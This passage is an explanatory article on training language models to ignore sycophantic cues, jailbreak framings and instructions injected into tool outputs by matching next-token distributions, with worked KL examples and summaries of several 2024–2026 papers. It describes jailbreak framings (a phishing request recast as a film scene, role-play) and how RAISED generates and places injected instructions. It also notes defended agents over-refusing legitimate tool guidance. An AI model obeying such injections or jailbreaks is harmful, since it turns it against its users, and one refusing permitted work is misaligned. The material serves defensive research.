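# Training language models to ignore prompt changes by matching next-token distributions

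## What the training does and where it came from

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on everything in the prompt, including parts that should make no difference, such as a user's guess at the answer, a fictional frame around a harmful request, or an instruction that someone planted in a web page. One family of training methods tries to make a model ignore such content by training it to predict what it would have predicted if the content weren't there.

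For example, the clean prompt could be the multiple-choice question "Which of these metals has the highest melting point, (A) iron, (B) tungsten, (C) platinum or (D) osmium?" The perturbed prompt is the same question followed by "I think the answer is C". A model about to write the letter of its answer might give the following probabilities (the numbers are invented).

| | A (iron) | B (tungsten) | C (platinum) | D (osmium) |
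|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Perturbed prompt | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The right answer is tungsten. The user's remark moved almost half of the probability onto platinum, and the model now gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) until the probabilities in the second row are close to those in the first.

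This procedure doesn't depend on tungsten being right. If the clean row had favoured osmium, the model would learn to answer osmium whatever the user thinks. So the method needs no answer key, but it can't improve the model's knowledge of metallurgy.

### Tokens, logits and the probability of a response

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark, or here a single letter. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

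$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is a temperature, normally 1. Only differences between logits matter. In the example, tungsten's logit stands 2.3 above platinum's on the clean prompt and 0.5 below it on the perturbed one, so the user's six words are worth 2.8 units of logit. The full set of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, is the next-token distribution. (The table shows four entries and pretends that the rest get nothing.)

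To write a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position. The part already written is the prefix. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over steps,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why the losses in this field are sums over positions.

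The prefix matters because models often reason before they answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5. On a question about oil spills with no hint in the prompt, the model reasoned that spills reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt hinted at B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on net, and it did not mention the hint. By the time a response like that reaches its answer letter, the prefix already contains the argument for the wrong option, so the training has to act on the reasoning as well as the letter.

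### Teacher, student and the divergence between them

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, changing its weights in small steps to lower a measure of error called the loss. Here, the loss compares the predictions of two copies of the same model. The teacher is a frozen copy that is given the clean prompt. The student is given the perturbed prompt, and its weights change during training. Both copies start with the same weights, so any initial difference between their predictions comes from the prompt.

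The teacher can supply its answer as a hard target or a soft one. A hard target is a single token, or a whole response, sampled from the teacher, and the student's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to that sample. In the example the teacher produces B in 70% of draws, for a loss of 1.11 (natural logarithms throughout), and D in 15% of draws, for a loss of 2.53. A soft target is the entire clean row of the table. The usual loss for a soft target is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

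$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is the average, over all tokens $v$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the two rows of the table, it is 0.53. Swapping the teacher and the student, which inverts the ratio and weights the average by the student's probabilities, gives 0.81. *B-OPSD* (2026), a paper on distilling a model into itself, uses the standard names forward KL for the teacher-weighted version and reverse KL for the student-weighted one.

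At a single position, hard and soft targets train the student towards the same distribution. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, the hard-target loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy (0.92 here), which the student cannot change. But a single sample is noisy. If the teacher samples D, the hard target pushes the student towards osmium and away from tungsten. The soft target removes that noise and keeps the information that osmium is the serious rival to tungsten and iron is not.

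Changing a prompt barely changes the probabilities of most next tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the distributions at the first token of the response under an identity prompt and a neutral one, in models with vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. In the high-divergence cases inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. A table with four columns is therefore a simplification, but a reasonable one.

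### Distillation and consistency regularisation

The technique combines two older lines of work. One is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) traces it to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. Later work adopted the version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which argues that a trained classifier's probabilities for wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot, and the label "BMW" doesn't include this information.

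Because such probabilities are often too small to affect the loss, Hinton and his co-authors raised the temperature $T$ in the softmax for both teacher and student, which flattens the distribution. At $T=2$, tungsten in the clean row above would fall from 0.70 to 0.47 and osmium would rise from 0.15 to 0.22. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the data used for the transfer. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

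In that work the teacher and student differ in size and read the same input. The other line, consistency regularisation, uses a single model and compares its outputs on two inputs. It grew out of semi-supervised learning, where labelled examples are scarce and unlabelled ones plentiful. Even without knowing the right label for an image, researchers can train a model to keep its prediction the same when the image changes slightly. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) used the model's current output distribution as a "virtual" label. For each input, they searched within a small radius for the change that would move the output distribution furthest, and trained the model to give the original distribution on the changed input. They looked for the worst change because of earlier evidence that training on random noise can leave a model vulnerable to changes in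 one particular direction.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replaced small numerical changes with realistic ones. For text, they paraphrased a passage by translating it into another language and back. Their method computes the model's output distributions on the original and the altered copy, then minimises a divergence between them. The original's distribution comes from a fixed copy of the current weights, so training adjusts only the prediction on the altered input. With 20 labelled film reviews plus unlabelled ones, they reached an error rate of 4.20% on a sentiment test, beating the best previous model, which had used 25,000 labels.

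Their method already has nearly everything in the opening example: two versions of an input, a frozen side, and a soft target. It also assumes that an alteration is valid only if the correct label stays the same, and all later methods use the same assumption. But it doesn't deal with sequences. A classifier gives one distribution per input, while a language model gives one at every position, each depending on the prefix, so training a language model this way also requires choosing which prefix to use.

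### Bias-augmented consistency training

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, credit Chua and colleagues with bringing consistency regularisation to the alignment of language models, that is, to making them behave as their developers intend. The method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses hard targets, and it is the one against which later papers compare soft matching. It has three steps:

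1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its response, reasoning included.
2. Add the biasing text to the prompt, for example a user's suggestion that a certain option is correct.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response when it reads the perturbed prompt.

The training uses the standard supervised fine-tuning loss. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes it as the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all the perturbed prompts $x$ in the set, where $y$ is the original model's response to the clean prompt.

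In the original experiment, Chua and colleagues chose at random which answer the biasing text favoured, so the user's suggestion was sometimes correct. Had it always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposes, which is also a bias. They used 64 paraphrases of the biasing text and varied its place in the prompt. To preserve the model's general behaviour, they mixed 10,000 of these examples with 10,000 ordinary instructions answered by the same model. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on its own responses to clean prompts, which separates the effect of the pairing from that of further training on its own text. BCT reduced the kind of biased reasoning it was trained against by 86% on held-out tasks, compared with 28% for the control.

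The paper doesn't explain why the team went back to hard targets five years after Xie's group had used soft ones, but the set-up suggests a reason. The team trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and such a service takes prompts paired with written responses.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They extended it from sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's refusals. They require the training responses to come from the model being trained, because responses from an older model can reduce the new model's abilities to the older one's level or teach it guidelines that its developer has since dropped. They also introduced a related method that matches the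 model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its outputs.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes BCT as enforcing consistency on "output token distributions". The phrase fairly describes BCT's aim but can mislead readers about the procedure, which trains the student on text sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's probabilities.

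### From sampled responses to whole distributions

By 2026 several groups were training on the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled text. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, object that BCT generates its targets once, in advance, and that models trained this way tend to memorise the surface of the training examples. In their method, the student answers the perturbed prompt itself. The frozen teacher then scores every token of that answer while reading the clean prompt, and training reduces the gap between the two models' log-probabilities. One of their test questions asks how inflation affects saving, with "THE ANSWER IS C." inserted. A model trained with BCT constructed an argument for C, while one trained with their method reasoned to the correct answer, D. This is a single example that they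 selected, so it does little more than illustrate the method's aim.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trains agents, which are models that call software tools and read the results, to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. The method records the teacher's next-token distributions along the teacher's own successful runs and trains the student to match them using forward KL. The student sometimes reads the clean context and sometimes the version containing the attack. The clean contexts are meant to limit drift, meaning change in the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on models that handle more than text, and adds a per-token KL penalty between the model's distributions under perturbed and clean prompts.

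The first two of these methods differ in which model writes the prefix. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the usual terms. Training is on-policy when the current student writes the responses on which the loss is computed, and off-policy, in that paper's usage, when the teacher writes them. Han and colleagues train on-policy, while Dhouib and colleagues train off-policy. BCT is also off-policy because it uses a fixed set of responses.

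Anyone running this training must first choose the prompt pairs, which define what the model will learn to ignore. Under Xie's condition, the change between the two prompts must not alter the right response. Adding a user's guess is an awkward case, because the guess is sometimes right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that BCT made the model less likely to follow helpful cues as well as harmful ones. It also tested two kinds of target that took account of whether the cue was correct, but neither made the model selective.

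The practitioner also has to choose a divergence (forward, reverse or a mixture) and a way to compute it. Storing the terms for the full vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory. Dhouib and colleagues keep the teacher's most probable tokens and lump the rest together, while Han and colleagues use only the token that the student wrote, which gives a noisier estimate. Finally, the practitioner needs tests that can catch a bad result. A low attack success rate (the share of attacked prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants) is not enough. Dhouib and colleagues point out that an agent that stops calling tools will score well on it while failing at the user's task.

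## Choosing the paired prompts and the side that sets the target

The pair of prompts is the only place where a developer specifies what the model should ignore. The student learns to keep using text that appears in both prompts, because the teacher uses it too, and to ignore text found only in the student's prompt.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the task. Irpan and colleagues give the example "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", where answer A is 5. The user's preference is irrelevant to a sum, but it would matter if the question were where to book dinner. Instructions inside a tool's output are harder to classify. Dhouib and colleagues describe an agent asked to change a user's password. A tool emails a verification code, which the agent has to read and enter. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool's output couldn't finish the job, but an attacker's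 instruction would arrive through the same channel and might look similar. Someone has to decide which of these texts serve the user's request and build the pairs accordingly.

### Kinds of pair

The simplest pair is a question and the same question with an opinion added. Han and colleagues used 14,222 pairs in which the teacher reads a multiple-choice question and the student reads the same question with a statement promoting a wrong answer. The user in Irpan's training pairs also prefers a wrong answer. Suggesting only wrong answers removes the safeguard of picking the suggested answer at random.

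The wording and position of the user's suggestion matter too. Chua and colleagues found that training on many paraphrases of the suggestion reduced kinds of biased reasoning absent from the training by 37%, compared with 20% for training on a single version. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* reports that training usually had a large effect on cues placed before the answer options, as in the training examples, and a much smaller effect on cues placed after them.

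A second kind of pair puts a frame around a harmful request. In one of Han's examples, the clean prompt asks outright for a phishing script, which the model refuses to write. The perturbed prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer talks a victim into giving up bank details. Irpan and colleagues also used role-play, prefixes and suffixes added to the request, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. These pairs involve a more debatable judgement than the opinion pairs. Films often depict fraud, and a developer who uses Han's pair has to decide that this particular scene deserves the same refusal as the direct request.

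The film prompt is a complete rewrite, so the two prompts share few words and differ in length. The loss still works because it compares only positions in the response. Suppose the clean prompt has 30 tokens and the perturbed one 90. The loss first compares the teacher's distribution for its 31st token with the student's for its 91st. Both models then read the same first response token, and the loss compares their distributions for the next one, continuing to the end of the response. At every step the two distributions cover the same vocabulary and follow the same response prefix. Irpan's activation matching needs tokens that both prompts share, because it compares internal states at positions in the prompt. The team found it more stable to train only on the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts, and a jailbreak that adds text at the end leaves few such tokens.

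The third kind plants an instruction in material that the model has to read. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the clean version of an image, audio or video file by blanking out only the region of the attacked version that holds the injected command, using a white patch, silence or black frames. The file keeps its dimensions and duration, so the student doesn't have to match a reference with a different layout. Training succeeds if the model stops responding to the injected region and stays as sensitive as before to everything else. The second condition rules out a model that ignores the whole file.

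Gautam and colleagues extend the idea to other prompt changes, including prompts that use examples to induce a persona and prompts that already contain the start of an answer.

In all of these pairs, the perturbed prompt contains something that the clean one lacks. Paraphrases and template changes alter only the prompt's form. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a study that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capitalization and spacing. Learning to ignore added text may not help much with such changes. After Chua and colleagues trained a model to ignore user suggestions, they tested whether it still changed its verdict when they swapped the order of two candidate answers. It improved no more than the control did. They suspect that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no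 explicit text for the model to ignore.

### A frozen target or a shared one

Africa and Mani write the general consistency loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\left(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\right)\right],$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two versions of the input $x$, $f_\theta$ is whatever the training compares (here the next-token distributions), and $d$ measures the distance between them. The formula treats both versions alike. It reaches zero when the two distributions agree, whichever of them moved. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also reach zero.

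In the metals example, the two rows of the table could come to match because the user's remark loses its effect, or because the model starts to favour platinum even when nobody has mentioned it. If the gradient of the forward KL flows through both rows, both happen to some extent. The gradient with respect to platinum's logit is 0.48 on the perturbed prompt and −0.18 on the clean one, so a step of gradient descent lowers that logit when the user suggests platinum and raises it when the user doesn't.

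The directed set-up prevents the second movement by treating the teacher's distribution as a constant, called stopping the gradient. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* notes that this changes only the direction of the update, not the value of the KL divergence.

The target can still move when its gradient is stopped. If the teacher is a copy of the student's current weights, refreshed at every step, each update for the perturbed prompt also slightly shifts the prediction on the clean prompt, which becomes the next step's target. The consistency loss doesn't correct this shift, so both predictions can drift a long way while the gap between them stays small. Xie and colleagues copied the current weights but also used labelled examples to guide training. The multimodal method also has the same weights on both sides, and it adds guidance from rewards for correct answers.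 Han, Dhouib and Hong and their colleagues have no such additional guidance, and all three teams freeze the teacher at its starting weights.

A frozen teacher needs a prompt on which its behaviour is worth copying, and a set of paraphrases may not include one. Sadrieh tested four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability came from the interaction between template and example. Choosing one template as the clean prompt would therefore help on some questions and hurt on others.

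In the symmetric set-up, no single wording sets the target. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier symmetric method, swarm distillation, in which each wording serves as both teacher and student. They prove that it pulls all the distributions towards their plain average. If three wordings give tungsten probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20, the average is 0.50, so training lowers the probability for the two wordings that worked as it raises it for the one that didn't. Hejabi and colleagues also cite a finding by Cao and colleagues that swarm distillation made models more consistent but less accurate.

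Their own method uses the answer that more than half of the wordings lead to as the training target for all of them, and skips the example if there is no majority. A second term pulls the wordings that led to other answers, and those with less confident answers, towards the average of the most confident wordings in the majority. Using the majority answer relies on earlier evidence that an answer is more likely to be correct when a model gives it under many wordings. If the model makes the same mistake under most wordings, the method would spread that mistake to the rest.

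Labels are a more reliable target where they exist. Prompt perturbation consistency learning, another method that Hejabi and colleagues describe, trains on the correct answer under both versions of the prompt and adds the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two output distributions to the loss. Sadrieh tested this method and found that the agreement it produced didn't carry over to data unlike the training data.

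The choice of set-up depends on whether the developer knows in advance which prompt is better. Developers usually know this for opinions, jailbreaks and planted instructions, so a frozen teacher is the natural choice. They usually can't tell which of two paraphrases is better, and a symmetric loss then needs labels or some kind of vote to keep the model from learning a poor compromise.

### Giving the teacher more than the student

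Han and colleagues also reverse the pair, giving the teacher extra helpful text that the student's prompt leaves out. In their example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) adds that children under 24 months shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and tells the model to include the warning without refusing to help. The student gets only the user's question and is trained to respond as though it had the guideline.

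The team calls this compression and calls the ordinary case invariance. In an invariance pair, the student sees everything the teacher sees, plus extra material it must learn to ignore. The student in a compression pair lacks some of the information that shaped the target, so it has to supply that information from its own weights. This can work if the model has already learned that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard but doesn't mention it, which is the situation Han and colleagues have in mind. If the model hasn't already learned the fact, it can only memorise it from the training examples, and there is no reason to expect it to produce other facts that those examples never mention. Han and colleagues therefore tested on safety domains that the training had not covered.

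Compression pairs can also transfer the teacher's behaviour imperfectly. In the printed example, the teacher's instructions ruled out a refusal, but the trained student declines to recommend a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes before warning about choking. This is only one response, but it is a reason to check whether the student learned the intended behaviour or a cruder version of it.

Dhouib and colleagues list other kinds of privileged text that other researchers have given the teacher: a document, a verified chain of reasoning and a user's follow-up message.

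### Which pairs to keep

The student copies whatever the teacher does on the clean prompt, so the developer has to remove pairs on which the teacher misbehaves. Irpan and colleagues ran the starting model on both versions of each harmful request and kept a pair only if the model refused the clean version and answered the framed one. That left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused. The first condition keeps the training from making the model consistently unsafe, a danger that Africa and Mani examine in detail. The second removes pairs from which the student has little to learn. Every remaining target is a refusal, which may teach the model to refuse too much. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that look harmful, with proper answers, but Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

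A pair can still be used when the teacher's clean answer is factually wrong. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), which trains models that take audio input to withstand noise and injected instructions, keeps that answer as the target because the aim is consistency. It makes an exception when the perturbation destroys the information needed to answer the question. If noise drowns out the recording or masking covers all of it, the target becomes "CANNOT DETERMINE", because training the student to reproduce the clean answer would teach it to guess.

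Most teams also include clean prompts among the student's inputs. The matching loss compares the student on the perturbed prompt with the teacher on the clean one, so it does not directly constrain the student's response to the clean prompt. Hong and colleagues point out that a loss of zero implies the injection has no effect on the student only if the student still behaves like the teacher on the clean prompt. *AnchorPrompt* and Dhouib's team train on clean inputs for this reason. Hong's team trains only on attacked inputs. At the start of training, their loss does not directly push the student to change its predictions at positions where the injection does not affect them. After training, the team measures how far the student's behaviour has moved on prompts with the injection erased.

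The training set should also include cases in which text of the suspect kind is legitimate. Otherwise, the model can fail ordinary tasks, as Dhouib and colleagues show. They tested versions of Google's Gemma on seven attack-free tasks, each of which required the agent to act on something it learned from a tool. The undefended model finished all seven. A model fine-tuned on fixed responses finished none, and SecAlign++, a defence that trains on preferred and rejected responses, finished three. In one task, a tool replied that the user's course couldn't open for enrolment until the syllabus was published, and both defended models went back to the user instead of publishing it. The team chose these tasks to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is.

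### How RAISED builds its training tasks

Dhouib and colleagues' method, RAISED, addresses this failure mainly through its data. A frozen copy of the model being defended writes the tasks, solves them and writes the attacks, in separate calls that share no memory.

To create a task, the model writes a small simulated world: a set of records, three to six tools as working Python functions, a user request, and a program that checks whether the request has been fulfilled. The request states a goal but not the steps, and reaching the goal typically takes three to eight interdependent tool calls.

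The team steers many of these tasks towards including legitimate guidance from tools. In some, a necessary step appears only in a tool's output. In others, a failed action returns the information needed to retry, or an action that seemed to finish the job turns out to be provisional. For the first kind, the team asks the generator 30% of the time to word the guidance like an injection, for example as an authoritative notice. The student then has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, because it can't succeed by distrusting everything that sounds like an order.

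Next, the model attempts the task through its normal tool interface. For tasks that change the records, the checking program must fail on the initial state and pass on the final one, which removes tasks that were complete before the model did anything. For tasks that only ask for information, the program checks the final answer. The team discards tasks the model can't solve. This is another form of teacher filtering, with a program doing the checking, and it limits the training set to tasks within the model's existing ability.

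The model writes an attack only after this. It receives a clean tool output and a malicious goal, and decides where in the output to insert the instruction. It doesn't see the user's request or the full solution, so the attack can't use knowledge that someone who controls only a web page or an email wouldn't have. If the attack needs a tool that the original task didn't include, the team adds that tool to both the clean and the injected contexts. Otherwise the student could learn to detect attacks by the presence of an unfamiliar tool.

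The process yields 10,000 solved tasks for each model. During training, the student receives the injected version half the time and the clean version the other half.

To test whether the steering mattered, Dhouib and colleagues generated another dataset without the prescribed task structures but otherwise in the same way. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, Gemma completed 80.8% of attack-free tasks when trained on this set, compared with 83.5% with steering. Training on an existing public dataset of tool conversations gave 80.1%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of situations and little from having the model write its own data. On a second test, AgentDyn, Gemma completed 56.7% of attack-free tasks without steering and 60.0% with it, but that difference is less certain because results there varied by more than two points between training runs.

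## Summing the difference over a response

A pair of prompts gives two next-token distributions at every position of the response, so a response of 300 tokens gives 300 comparisons. Training needs a single number, and the obvious way to get one is to add up the 300 KL divergences. On average, this sum equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, provided that the responses are sampled from the model whose distribution comes first in the KL divergence.

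### The chain rule

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the teacher writes the whole response $y$ to the clean prompt, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the student writes it in reply to the perturbed prompt. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be their next-token distributions at position $t$, both given the same prefix $y_{<t}$. Since $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are products over positions, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

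$$\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \sum_t \log \frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}$$

The forward KL between whole responses is the average of the left-hand side over responses that the teacher writes. On the right-hand side, take one position at a time. Given a prefix, the teacher draws its next token from $p_t$, so the average of that position's term is $\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$. This is just the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the teacher's prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

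$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

By the same derivation with the models swapped, the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, is the expected sum of per-step reverse KLs on prefixes sampled from the student. In both cases, the prefixes come from the first distribution in the divergence.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the reverse version to analyse a defence against jailbreaks. Its proof handles responses of different lengths by repeating the end-of-response token forever once a model has written it. Both models then predict that token with certainty, so the padding adds nothing to the sum.

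### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. Each cell in the first two rows below gives two probabilities, first for A and then for B.

| | First token | Second token after A | Second token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Student | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Forward KL | 0.3348 | 0 | 0.5108 |
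| Reverse KL | 0.3819 | 0 | 0.3681 |

The teacher starts with B in 20% of its responses, so the forward KL over whole responses is 0.3348 + 0.2 × 0.5108 = 0.437 nats (the unit for KL computed with natural logarithms). The student starts with B in 60% of its responses, so the reverse KL is 0.3819 + 0.6 × 0.3681 = 0.603 nats.

With only four possible responses, it is easy to check both figures without the chain rule.

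| Response | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Log of the ratio, teacher to student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.693 |
| AB | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.693 |
| BA | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.511 |
| BB | 0.10 | 0.54 | −1.686 |

Weighting the last column by the teacher's probabilities gives 0.437. Weighting it by the student's probabilities and reversing the sign gives 0.603.

One can also compute the forward KL at each step on prefixes that the student writes. This gives 0.3348 + 0.6 × 0.5108 = 0.641, which equals neither of the two divergences between whole responses.

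### Who writes the prefix

The choice of prefixes determines how much a disagreement counts. In the example, the two models disagree after B. Teacher-written prefixes give this disagreement a weight of 0.2, even though the student reaches B in 60% of its own responses. Student-written prefixes would give it a weight of 0.6. The mismatch can be far larger in a jailbreak. A teacher that reads a bare request for a phishing script will almost never begin with "Sure, here is", while a student that reads the same request with a jailbreak added may do so most of the time.

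Dhouib and colleagues pair forward KL with the teacher's own runs, as the chain rule requires, but their loss averages only over the teacher's successful runs rather than over everything it might write. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the other matching pair, reverse KL on student-written responses. Hong and colleagues use forward KL on student-written responses, the mismatched pair that gives 0.641 in the example.

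The mixed version is a valid training loss. Each term is still zero only where the two models agree, and a student that matches the teacher everywhere has zero loss under any of these combinations. The combinations differ when the student can't match the teacher everywhere, because they penalize the same disagreement by different amounts.

The mixed loss also gives a guarantee about whole responses, though a weaker one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that this distance, taken over whole responses, is at most the sum of the expected per-step distances on student-written prefixes. In the example, the distance is 0.44 and the sum is 0.64. If the KL in either direction is small, the per-step distance is also small, so a small mixed loss means the whole-response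 distributions are close. This bound can be looser than the one from a true sequence KL by a factor of up to the square root of the response length.

A third option is to take prefixes from a fixed dataset that neither model wrote. If the dataset in the example contained only the response AA, the forward loss would be 0.3348, whatever the student did after B. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* trains this way. It calls this teacher forcing, which means feeding a model a given text instead of its own output. The term is unrelated to the frozen teacher. The paper acknowledges that its loss would estimate the KL between whole responses only if the model had written the prefixes itself under the perturbed prompt.

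A student may generate an argument for the wrong option before it reaches the answer letter, as GPT-3.5 did on the oil-spill question. Given the same argument, a teacher may well assign that option a high probability too, so the two distributions can be nearly the same at the letter. The difference is then at the earlier tokens where the argument turned toward the wrong option, and the sum over positions includes those tokens.

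The teacher has to detect where the student's response goes wrong, even though the teacher would rarely generate such text itself. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replayed a harmful answer and found that the teacher's preferred alternatives to the student's tokens led back to a refusal, but this is a single case.

### Holding the prefixes fixed in the gradient

When the student writes the prefixes, changing its weights changes two things: its predictions at each prefix, and which prefixes it reaches. If $k(y)$ is the sum of the per-step divergences along a response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, the full gradient has a term for each:

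$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q_\theta}\big[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at the prefixes the student has reached. The second makes the student less likely to write responses along which the two models disagree a lot. Hong's and Akhondzadeh's teams both drop the second term by treating the sampled responses as fixed text when they compute the gradient. With teacher-written prefixes there is no second term, because the teacher's weights never change.

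In the two-token example, the student's probability of starting with B is 0.6. Raising it increases the reverse KL at a rate of 2.16 nats per unit of probability. The first step contributes 1.79 of this. The other 0.37 comes from reaching the troublesome prefix more often, and training on fixed prefixes omits it.

Now suppose the student can't improve its predictions after B. Training with the full gradient would lower its probability of starting with B to about 0.15, below the teacher's 0.2, because its predictions after B match the teacher's poorly. Training with fixed prefixes would bring that probability to 0.2. With fixed prefixes, the student therefore learns to copy the teacher's distribution at each prefix it reaches, but not to avoid prefixes that lead to poor matches later.

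In a long response, the missing term could matter more and would be noisier to estimate, because one early token affects hundreds of later divergences. If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both versions have the same solution.

Akhondzadeh's team updates the student several times between rounds of sampling, so the responses come from a slightly older version. To compensate, the team multiplies each token's loss by the current student's probability of writing that token divided by the older version's, keeping this weight between 0.8 and 1.2. This is a further approximation, because the weights don't fully correct for the change in how often the student reaches each prefix.

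### Sum or mean

The chain rule gives a sum, but most of these methods divide by the number of tokens. Hong's team and the multimodal paper average over the tokens of each response. Akhondzadeh and colleagues do the same for attacked prompts and then average over responses. For the harmless prompts included to limit drift, they take a single average over all tokens from all responses.

Suppose a batch contains a refusal of 20 tokens and an answer of 500. Averaging the loss within each response first gives the two responses equal weight, so a token in the refusal counts 25 times as much as a token in the answer. Averaging over all 520 tokens gives each token equal weight, so the answer gets 96% of the total. A plain sum also weights tokens equally, but the loss, and usually the gradient, grows with the length of the responses.

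Averaging within each response also dilutes a disagreement at one point. If two models differ by 2 nats at the first token and agree from then on, the sum is 2 nats for a response of any length, but the mean is 0.1 nats for 20 tokens and 0.004 nats for 500. The first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses, so a per-response mean gives those tokens the least weight when the student writes a long harmful answer.

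A divergence that looks negligible per token can also be large over a whole response. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2.56 nats over 256 tokens, the longest response that Akhondzadeh's team samples in training. That is more than four times the larger of the two sequence divergences in the example above, where the student writes BB in 54% of cases and the teacher in 10%.

### Prefixes that never occur in training

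Training on a fixed response also leaves the model's predictions along other responses undetermined, as the dataset containing only AA showed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues develop this into an argument about safety training. A common defence fine-tunes the model to answer attacked prompts with a prescribed refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't do that." The loss then depends only on the model's predictions along that sentence.

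Their argument uses what they call the recovery probability, $r(w)$. This is the probability that a model which has already written the prefix $w$ will go on to refuse the original request. Considering the next token $v$ gives a recursion, where $\pi(v \mid w)$ is the model's probability for $v$ after $w$, and $wv$ is the prefix with $v$ appended:

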